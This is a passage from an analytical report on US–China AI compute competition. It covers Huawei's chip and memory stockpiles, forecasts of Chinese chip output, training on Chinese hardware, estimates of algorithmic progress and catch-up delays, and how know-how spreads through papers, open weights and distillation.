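| Country's stock, 9% fail each year | 2 million | 1.82 million | 1.66 million |
| Share of the world | 10% | 3.6% | 1.3% |

The country's share falls almost entirely because of growth elsewhere. After two years, the country would still have more than 16 times the 100,000 H100e needed to complete a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations in 100 days.

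### Huawei's stockpile of parts

Huawei stockpiled logic dies, which are the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and stacks of HBM. These parts provide no compute until a manufacturer assembles them into finished chips, and production uses them up.

The dies came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of them in violation of export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought the wafers they were cut from through another Chinese company, Sophgo. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so Huawei had enough for up to 1.45 million chips.

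Chinese companies also acquired about 13 million HBM stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million. Samsung shipped 7 million of these in December 2024, between the announcement of US controls on HBM and the compliance deadline. A 910C needs eight 16-gigabyte stacks, so 13 million were enough for about 1.6 million chips.

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much of this memory was left:

1. The 13 million stacks held about 208 million gigabytes. If Huawei received 80%, it had 166 million.
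2. In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs, with 64 gigabytes each, and 610,000 910Cs, with 128 gigabytes each. Allowing for the fifth of chips that fail in packaging, this used 122 million gigabytes.
3. The remaining 45 million gigabytes were enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs.
4. Huawei also used smuggled HBM in 2025, which saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

In the model, Huawei uses all of this memory to make 430,000 910Cs in 2026, which exhausts its stockpile. Epoch AI did not observe this, and Huawei could be holding some memory back. But rising prices give it a strong reason to use what it has. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that the price of a 910C board rose from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000 between January and September.

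### Where the bottleneck is

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, now makes most of Huawei's new logic dies. Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. Yield falls quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies made with the same process would work. On the same assumptions, about 18% of the 910C's 665 mm² dies would work, as would about 35% of the 400 mm² dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield, even though this reduces the computing power of each chip.

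Even so, SMIC can probably make enough dies. Patel and colleagues estimated that it could make enough for more than 5 million Huawei 910Cs in 2026, but that Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. But SMIC's best process fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as the one Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI expects that gap to last until 2030 because export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China.

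Memory is the main bottleneck. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expected to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so a large part of each year's increase comes too late for that year's chips.

Huawei has partly designed around the memory shortage. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR processes the user's prompt, a task that depends less on memory speed, and probably uses a slower kind of memory that China already makes in quantity. The 950DT generates the answer and has faster memory. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models and predicted that, without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make a million chips in 2026. Epoch AI now expects Huawei to make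 750,000 of the 950PR alone.

Reports from the autumn suggest that the HBM shortage is worse than Epoch AI assumed. Its model includes 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026, but *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Huawei has told some customers its next chip, the 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. The 960DT is due in early 2027 (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026).

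Stan also describes how some of this memory gets into China. Packaging firms elsewhere in Asia attach it to weak processors that nobody wants. Because US rules classify the package by its processor, it can be shipped to Hong Kong under the processor's export code. Couriers carry it across the border, and workshops melt the solder to remove the memory, often damaging it. A Shenzhen broker said the price of one HBM3E unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. Stan relies on anonymous dealers and does not say how much memory enters China this way.

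These costs have raised the price of finished chips. Reuters reports that the 950DT costs more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), up 20% to 50% in two months. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000 when it calculated that Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar. At the higher price, the B300 offers more than six times as much.

China is strong in packaging, which joins the dies and memory into one chip, and Huawei will need that strength. The company plans to double performance in each of its next two chip generations, but SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the improvement must therefore come from larger dies or more dies per package, so each failed package will waste more silicon. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies, but not in an Ascend chip until 2030, about two years after Nvidia.

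Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks CANN could improve quickly as more Chinese developers use it and report problems. Huawei compensates for weak chips by linking more of them, and a system due in late 2026 will link up to 8,192. Chips far apart in that system share connections, so its real speed will depend heavily on how well the software keeps related work on nearby chips.

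### Huawei's output in 2026 and the forecast to 2030

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026:

| Chip | Source of memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and previously smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Together these chips equal about 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23 million H100e from Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. By this measure, Huawei's newest chip, the 950, equals about half an H100, while its older 910C equals about three-quarters. If Huawei makes 80% of China's AI compute, as Epoch AI assumes elsewhere in its model, the national total is about 1.1 million H100e, or roughly 60% of what ChinaTalk found inside the country in April.

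The forecasts for later years depend mostly on memory:

| Scenario | Huawei's output (H100e a year) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | 1% of 2028 output |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM added | About 11 million | 11% of 2028 output |
| 2030, very rapid growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12% to 18% of 2028 output |

Epoch AI considers smuggling on the scale of the second row implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. The 2030 figure is a rough calculation that assumes Chinese memory makers expand even faster than analysts expect and that Huawei's chips keep doubling in performance. If the figure is right, Huawei would be making four to six times as much compute each year as ChinaTalk counted for all of China, including rented chips, in April 2026, but it would still be far behind Nvidia.

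Some forecasters are more optimistic about China. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman wrote that if recent trends held, Chinese chips might match Western ones in memory speed within a generation, though they warned that HBM controls were an obstacle. This has not happened. Huawei's 950DT moves 4 terabytes a second, while Nvidia's B300 moves 8 and its newer Rubin moves 22. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, because by then China may have its own advanced lithography and American companies may be short of electricity. Epoch AI's forecast stops in 2030, so it does not rule this out.

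At the other extreme, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. This looks too pessimistic, because by Epoch AI's count a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 level.

### Training on Chinese chips

Chinese developers have mostly used foreign chips for training. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. Two recent cases suggest this is starting to change.

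DeepSeek said in April 2026 that it had optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that some of the training ran on them. But training has several stages. Pre-training, in which the model learns from trillions of words, takes a large cluster of chips that constantly exchange data. Much of the later training runs copies of the model to generate and score answers, which is closer to inference. *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder reportedly mentioned an allocation of 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham concludes that these could handle DeepSeek's inference and much of its later-stage training, but finds no proof that they were used for pre-training.

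The evidence is stronger for Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, which says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham tested whether this was feasible:

1. LongCat uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the total is about 10^25.
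2. Meituan said its chips had less memory than an 80-gigabyte H800, which rules out the 910C and 950 and points to something like the 910B.
3. If the chips achieved 30% of their rated speed, as Huawei has reported for a smaller run, and lost a realistic amount of time to failures, the job needed about 1.7 million chip-days.
4. With 50,000 chips, that is about 33 days.

Meituan's account is therefore plausible, though the company has not published how long the run took or how often chips failed. LongCat performs well below the best models. The cluster was also small by American standards, since 50,000 910Bs equal about 19,000 H100e.

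Huawei's data centre at Horinger is more than four times as large. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to track its growth from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, and projects 141,000 in early 2028. With Cunningham's assumptions about speed and lost time, the 81,000 H100e could perform roughly 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days if Huawei linked them all for one run. That is 8 to 16 times what LongCat needed and a sixth to a third of what xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025.

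Horinger also uses a lot of electricity for its computing capacity. It has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity but 18% of its power capacity (170 megawatts, compared with the 946 megawatts listed in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026)).

Newer Huawei chips would make larger training runs easier, but they would still be much slower than Nvidia's. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's 950DTs could repeat the pre-training of Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in about 49 days, while 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s would take about five. Developers also need compute to test designs and data, and the final run may be a fifth or less of the total, so a developer would need the Huawei cluster for much of a year.

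Training K3 took an estimated 2.4 × 10^25 operations. At the same speed, a training run as large as Grok 4's would take 50,000 Huawei 950DT chips nearly three years. Finishing it in 100 days would require about 500,000 chips, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 320,000 in 2026.

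## How algorithmic progress reduces the hardware a capability needs

A Chinese developer can match Grok 4 with a smaller training run than Grok 4's, because better methods and data reduce the number of operations later developers need. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a country limited to a tenth of the compute the leader used for a training run would match the resulting model in about two years at the low end of the range and about seven months at the high end.

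### Two effects of one improvement

More efficient training produces both the access effect and the performance effect, terms that Pilz and colleagues introduced. Suppose a better training method makes every operation worth three of the old ones. A country with one unit of compute can then do what used to take three units, and a country with ten can do what used to take 30. Researchers account for this gain with a measure called effective compute, which is the number of operations in a training run multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date.

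If efficiency triples every year and neither country adds chips, the rival's effective compute grows from 1 unit to 3, 9 and 27 over three years, while the leader's grows from 10 to 30, 90 and 270. Shortly after the second year, the rival passes the leader's starting level of 10 units and can train the model that only the leader could train before (the access effect). By then the leader, still ten times ahead, has about 100 units and a much better model (the performance effect).

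Pilz and colleagues also distinguish performance, which they measure directly (for example, as accuracy on a test set), from capability, which is what a model can do in the world. Performance improves continuously with compute, but a capability may appear abruptly. A rival whose model performs slightly worse than the leader's earlier model may therefore lack an important capability entirely and then gain it within a few months.

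### How long the rival has to wait

The lag formula given earlier applies to a rival whose budget stays the same. If the rival's capacity also grows, the delay depends on three numbers:

- G is the size of the leader's training run divided by the largest run the rival could mount at the time.
- a is the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year.
- g is the factor by which the rival's own capacity grows each year.

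After t years, the requirement has fallen by a factor of a^t, and the rival's largest possible run has grown by a factor of g^t. The rival catches up when the two together make up the original gap:

(a × g)^t = G, so t = ln G ÷ ln(a × g)

If the rival adds no chips, g is 1 and the result is the same as in the earlier formula. For a tenfold gap, the delays are:

| Yearly fall in the compute requirement (a) | No new chips (g = 1) | Capacity doubles each year (g = 2) |
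|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 11 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 6 months |

A tenfold gap is realistic. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, did together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). That spending covers inference and experiments as well as large training runs, so it is only a rough guide to G. Among single sites, Colossus 2 has about 14 times the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, while the gap between whole countries is about fivefold.

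The choice among these ratios has a limited effect on the delay because the formula takes the logarithm of G. If the requirement falls sixfold a year and the rival adds no chips, a ratio of 5 gives a delay of 11 months and a ratio of 14 gives 18 months. To double the delay from a tenfold gap, the leader would need a hundredfold gap. Changes in a have a much bigger effect, since a rise from 3 to 9 halves any delay.

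Doubling capacity every year would be hard for China. Its own factories were on course to add about 60% to the compute inside the country in 2026. If its largest training run grew at the same pace, a tenfold gap would take 12 months to close at a = 6. To reach g = 2, China would also need to import, smuggle or rent chips, or concentrate more of its hardware in one place.

The formula gives the delay for one capability, and the delay for the next may be longer. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A leader with a tenfold advantage that kept up this pace would, a year later, train a model with 50 times the compute available to a rival with constant capacity. At a = 6, the rival's delay would rise from 1.3 to 2.2 years. If the rival doubled its capacity each year, the delay would rise from 11 to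 16 months.

At these rates, if the leader gained two capabilities one year apart, a rival with constant computing capacity would gain them about 1.9 years apart. The leader's spending is still growing. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising about fourfold a year and came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Estimates of the rate

The first measurements came from image recognition. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 over the next seven years, or about 1.7 a year. A later study with data up to 2022 found that the requirement halved every nine months, or fell by a factor of 2.5 a year.

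The standard estimate for language models is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of 3 a year. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI. The study fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, relating each one's performance to its size, training data and date. It covers only pre-training, and with updated data its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64. In a February 2026 article, Ho identifies another weakness in one of his papers, which assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Some clearly have better methods and data than others, and a critic has argued that this could make the estimate much too high or much too low.

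Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a different method. The difficulty with comparing models over several years is that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, soon become too easy. So they took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed all the models and benchmarks on one scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. They then estimated algorithmic progress in two steps:

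1. They assumed that capability = k × ln(training compute) + b, where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. Meta's Llama models come in families that share a training recipe, so differences within a family should come from compute alone. Three families with four models each gave an average k of 0.168.
2. With k fixed, they calculated b for the other models. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute requirement therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6 a year.

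The models with the highest b at each date, meaning those that got the most out of their compute, improved faster, by a factor of about 9 a year. This rate may be more relevant to a country short of chips, because some of the most capable models owed their position to very large budgets.

The weak point of both figures is k, which depends on only 12 models. The first two Llama families imply factors of 5 and 4 a year, but the third, Llama 3.1, implies 20. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to leave it out.

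On their scale, a tenfold gap in compute corresponds to a capability gap of about 0.39 units (k times the natural logarithm of 10), roughly the distance between OpenAI's o1 (2.28) and GPT-5 (2.65). The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, so this is about eight months of progress. The delay is shorter than the 1.3 years in the table because it assumes that the rival increases its compute as fast as the leader does.

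### Why catch-up progress matters for a country behind

Algorithmic progress can refer to two rates. One is how fast the leader's best possible model improves if the leader's compute stays fixed. The other, catch-up progress, is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. The two rates are equal in the model of Pilz and colleagues, because one gain in efficiency produces both effects.

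Unlike a pioneer, a follower knows that the capability is possible, may know which methods worked, and can train on the stronger model's outputs (distillation). Ho points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but does not raise the highest level that the same compute can reach. It therefore has an access effect but little or no performance effect, so the follower gains on the leader. The delay formula estimates when the rival will match a model that already exists, so *a* should be the catch-up rate. Ho and colleagues' factor of 6 may be too low for this purpose because they excluded distilled models.

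The highest estimate comes from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures catch-up directly, using models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for the least training compute. A weighted average of the slopes shows the compute required falling by a factor of about 60 a year, or halving every two months. The median slope gives a factor of 16. The author, Scher, considers a factor of 20 most likely for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

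The median is the better guide, because each line has only a few points and one unusual model can change its slope enormously. Ho notes that one line implied a 30,000-fold fall in a year. He also gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to more than 200-million-fold in a year. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI already had better methods than xAI, and a line drawn through the two models would show that difference as progress over time.

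| Estimate | What it covers | Central factor a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Mostly pre-training, no distilled models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | Mostly pre-training, no distilled models | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16 | |
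| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 60 | |

In February 2026, Ho's own best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the factor is between 2 and 50. At the tenfold rate, a state with a tenth of the leader's compute and no new chips would reach the same capability one year later. The 80% range gives a delay of seven months to 3.3 years. Ho describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy" but thinks it supports a severalfold fall each year, because different methods agree on that much.

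The practical difference between these rates is easiest to see in chips. A run of 3 × 10^26 operations takes about 100,000 H100s for 100 days. To match the resulting model in the same 100 days, a later developer would need:

| Years later | a = 3 | a = 6 | a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,000 | 17,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 2,800 | 28 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 460 | Fewer than 1 |

At a = 6, a cluster like the one Meituan says it used for LongCat, equal to about 19,000 H100s, would be large enough after one year. At a = 60, a single chip would be enough after three years. *The Closing Window* warns that if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments could probably no longer control AI by controlling compute.

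At a factor of 60 a year, a requirement of 100,000 chips would fall to one chip within three years. That is hard to believe, so the rate probably cannot last for any single capability. It could still matter if it held only at first, because a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute needs only the first tenfold reduction.

### The price of using a model

The price of using a model of a given quality is a separate measure, and it has also fallen fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model reached that score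 for $0.0004 a question.

The price of a given capability falls fastest at the start, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. Training compute may not follow the same pattern, but a similar slowdown would explain why catch-up can look so fast over short periods.

The delay formula should not use 13, because that figure reflects the price of inference, which can also fall when hardware gets cheaper or companies accept lower profits. Neither helps a country that cannot buy the new hardware. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tries to isolate the effect of better algorithms by looking only at open-weight models, which many competing companies can offer, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This leaves a factor of about 3 a year.

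Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines this result with three estimates of training efficiency and arrives at a factor of about 2.5 a year (range 1.5 to 7.5). His paper is about AI that speeds up AI research, where inference efficiency determines how many automated researchers a stock of chips can run. With a factor of 3, a country with a fixed stock of chips can serve three times as many users a year later at the same quality.

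Other price estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* cites one in which the price per token falls 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. A second estimate finds a 24.5-fold fall on one mathematics benchmark and a 3.2-fold fall on another.

### The objection that the gains depend on scale

The delay formula assumes that a better method saves everyone the same share of their compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence that this assumption is false for most measured gains. They started with the result of the 2024 study, which implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

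First, they trained small language models with and without individual improvements, such as better optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters) and better ways of encoding word order. Most of these reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed performance by a factor of less than two. All the tested changes together, including a new architecture, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. They could not test three other changes: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Including published estimates for these raised the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

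They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. LSTMs, which read text one token at a time, were the standard design for language models before Transformers replaced them after 2017. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. If the trend continues to the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023 (about 10^22 operations), this change alone reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352.

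A second improvement, a better balance between model size and training data, also saves more compute in larger runs. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more data. A rule published in 2020 recommended too little data, and a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla corrected it. The mistake wasted little compute in small runs, but at 2023 scale, correcting it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

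By this reconstruction, efficiency improved by a factor of 3,360 from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1 times per year. The two improvements that depend on scale account for 88% of the gain in logarithmic terms. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6.

Developers with more compute have gained more from algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues think the gain over a decade may have been only 20-fold for a run of 10^16 operations, which is tiny by current standards. That is less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware.

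This would weaken the access effect relative to the performance effect in competition between two countries. Suppose a new method is worth a doubling of compute to the rival and an eightfold increase to the leader, because the leader trains at ten times the scale. The leader's advantage in effective compute then grows from tenfold to fortyfold. The rival can do more than before, but it is further behind the leader.

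A developer that can run only small experiments may also fail to recognise such a method. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms could even perform worse at small scale but better at large scale. This supports the view Hampton reported, that a country short of chips will struggle to find better methods for itself. This difficulty matters less if the leader tests the methods and others can learn the results.

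The measured rate also depends on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. These models seem to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the yearly improvement measured against that baseline is zero.

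*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, illustrates the problem with an example. Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, then train larger models until 2025 without improving the algorithms further. If the Transformer's advantage is ten times greater at 2025 scale than it was in 2018, the usual method records a tenfold algorithmic gain over those seven years, although the algorithms have not changed. The essay estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself, improvements to the core algorithm since 2018 have produced less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. Its author says he is not an expert.

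### Ho's response and the effect on the delay

Ho takes the objection seriously. Writing about an earlier version of the study, which put the rate at 2.23 a year, he agrees that scale probably explains a good part of the measured progress. He adds that most estimates, including his own, were misleading about its causes. But he does not accept that it explains everything, for three main reasons:

- The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and the results extend the trend to 10^23. The importance of scale could itself change over five orders of magnitude.
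- Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on better data, and they left out post-training, the later stages that turn a pre-trained model into a useful system.
- Models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale.

Ho suspects that better data accounts for most of the progress. Developers now filter their training text heavily and use other models to write more of it, and the leading companies spend billions of dollars on data. He finds it hard to explain the numbers with algorithms alone. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not that different.

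The delay formula should count only improvements that arrived after the leader trained its model. A leader that first reached a capability in 2025 was already using a Transformer and knew how much data to use. The compute it used already reflects those savings, so they cannot reduce the compute a rival needs for the same capability in 2026. If all measured progress came from using old inventions at larger scale, a would be 1. A rival with no new chips would then never catch up, and one that doubled its capacity every year would need 3.3 years to close a tenfold gap.

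Two pieces of evidence suggest that a is well above 1. First, Ho compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The newer model does much better on a test of general knowledge, and he calculates an improvement of between 2 and 5 times a year. Growth in scale cannot explain this, because both models used about the same amount of training compute. Second, the catch-up estimates compare recent models, nearly all of which are Transformers from after the 2022 correction. The switch from LSTMs therefore cannot explain differences in their efficiency, although distillation and differences between laboratories still affect the comparison.

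A more modest case is nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. One guess, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is that this 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better algorithms, 2.5 from software that uses the chips better, and 8 from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is a factor of 100 in seven years, or 1.9 a year. At that rate, a tenfold gap takes 3.5 years to close. But GPT-2 was a very small model, and Gundlach and colleagues would expect progress to be slowest for small models.

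The findings about small developers apply less to China. The training run used to represent 2023 had about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. Training Moonshot's Kimi K3 took an estimated 2.4 × 10^25, almost 2,000 times as many. Chinese developers have less compute than American ones, but they train at a scale where the Transformer and the corrected use of data already give very large savings. The slow progress at small scale is a bigger obstacle for Russia, which has far less hardware.

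The evidence fits a range of rates for the yearly fall in the hardware a capability needs better than any single rate. A country that can use the best published methods, good data and the outputs of stronger models can plausibly expect the hardware requirement to fall by a factor of 6 to 10 a year. At that rate, it would close a tenfold gap in 12 to 15 months without adding chips. A country that had to rely on its own improvements might reduce the requirement by a factor of only 2 or 3 a year, and would need two to three years to close the same gap.

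## How technical know-how reaches a country that is behind

Which of those rates applies to a country depends on how much its developers can learn from others. They can read published papers, download open-weight models, train on the outputs of stronger models, hire researchers from leading companies, or steal others' work. They can also make their own discoveries, as China's best laboratories now regularly do.

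### Published papers

A paper explains the idea behind a method, often in enough detail for another laboratory to rebuild it. It usually leaves out the training data and most of the experiments that failed. Even so, another laboratory can adopt a published method in less than a year. In April 2024 researchers at Meta published multi-token prediction, a method in which a model learns to predict several tokens ahead instead of one. DeepSeek used it in V3 that December. DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, uses Muon, an optimizer that other researchers had published in 2024 and 2025, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

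Leading companies can slow the spread of their methods by publishing less, but a rival may find the same methods independently. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that US companies had discovered some of DeepSeek's methods first and kept them secret. Because of this secrecy, DeepSeek may have needed more time and compute to find those methods itself.

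### Open-weight models

An open-weight release passes on a finished model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the larger version of V4, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Most are stored in four bits each, so the model takes up roughly 800 gigabytes, and anyone with a one-gigabit connection can download it in about two hours. The recipient can run and adapt the model, but still needs chips to do so and does not learn how to train a better one. The developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, even if it keeps its next one private.

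The strongest open-weight models now come from China, so China gains less from open releases than it once did from American ones such as Llama. Other countries gain more, including Russia, which has too few chips for a large training run but can use a Chinese model instead. American companies also use these models. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, nearly 200 US start-ups have asked Washington not to cut off their access.

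### Distillation

Distillation trains a "student" model on examples produced by a stronger "teacher" model. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation drawing on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a case from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They then further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. OpenAI had released the first version of o1 only two months earlier.

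A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that training on an American model's outputs appeals to Chinese companies short of compute because one expensive query can solve a hard problem and give them an answer to reuse in training as often as they like. An earlier Reuters review, AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had also trained Chinese systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

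The student learns skills shown in the examples, such as how to work through a mathematics problem. It can also pick up the teacher's habits. CSIS notes that early DeepSeek models often answered "I'm ChatGPT" when users asked what they were. The student does not get the teacher's parameters, design or training data, and it may remain weak at tasks the examples do not cover. Learning from the examples also requires a capable base model, which still takes a lot of compute to build.

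A company that distils its own model can pass on more. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, while an outside customer usually sees only the token it picks. DeepSeek used the full set of probabilities when it built V4. It first trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields. It then had one student model write its own answers and adjusted the student to reduce the gap between its probabilities and a specialist's:

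gap = Σ p(student) × ln[p(student) ÷ p(specialist)], summed over every possible next token

A developer who has only the teacher's text cannot calculate this gap, so it learns less from each answer.

### The accusation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

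According to the agencies, the companies got around geographic restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", which pass on requests and hide who sent them. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. If they lost access through one account or provider, their software switched automatically to another.

The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train V3 and R1, but most of them came out after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so they could have contributed only to later updates of V3 and R1.

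The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 widely in June 2026, and K3 came out in July. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, an analysis of published model weights, assumes that K3's main training run took two to three months. The run therefore probably began before Fable 5 was public. If the agencies are right, Moonshot added the Fable data late in training, within weeks of Fable 5's release.

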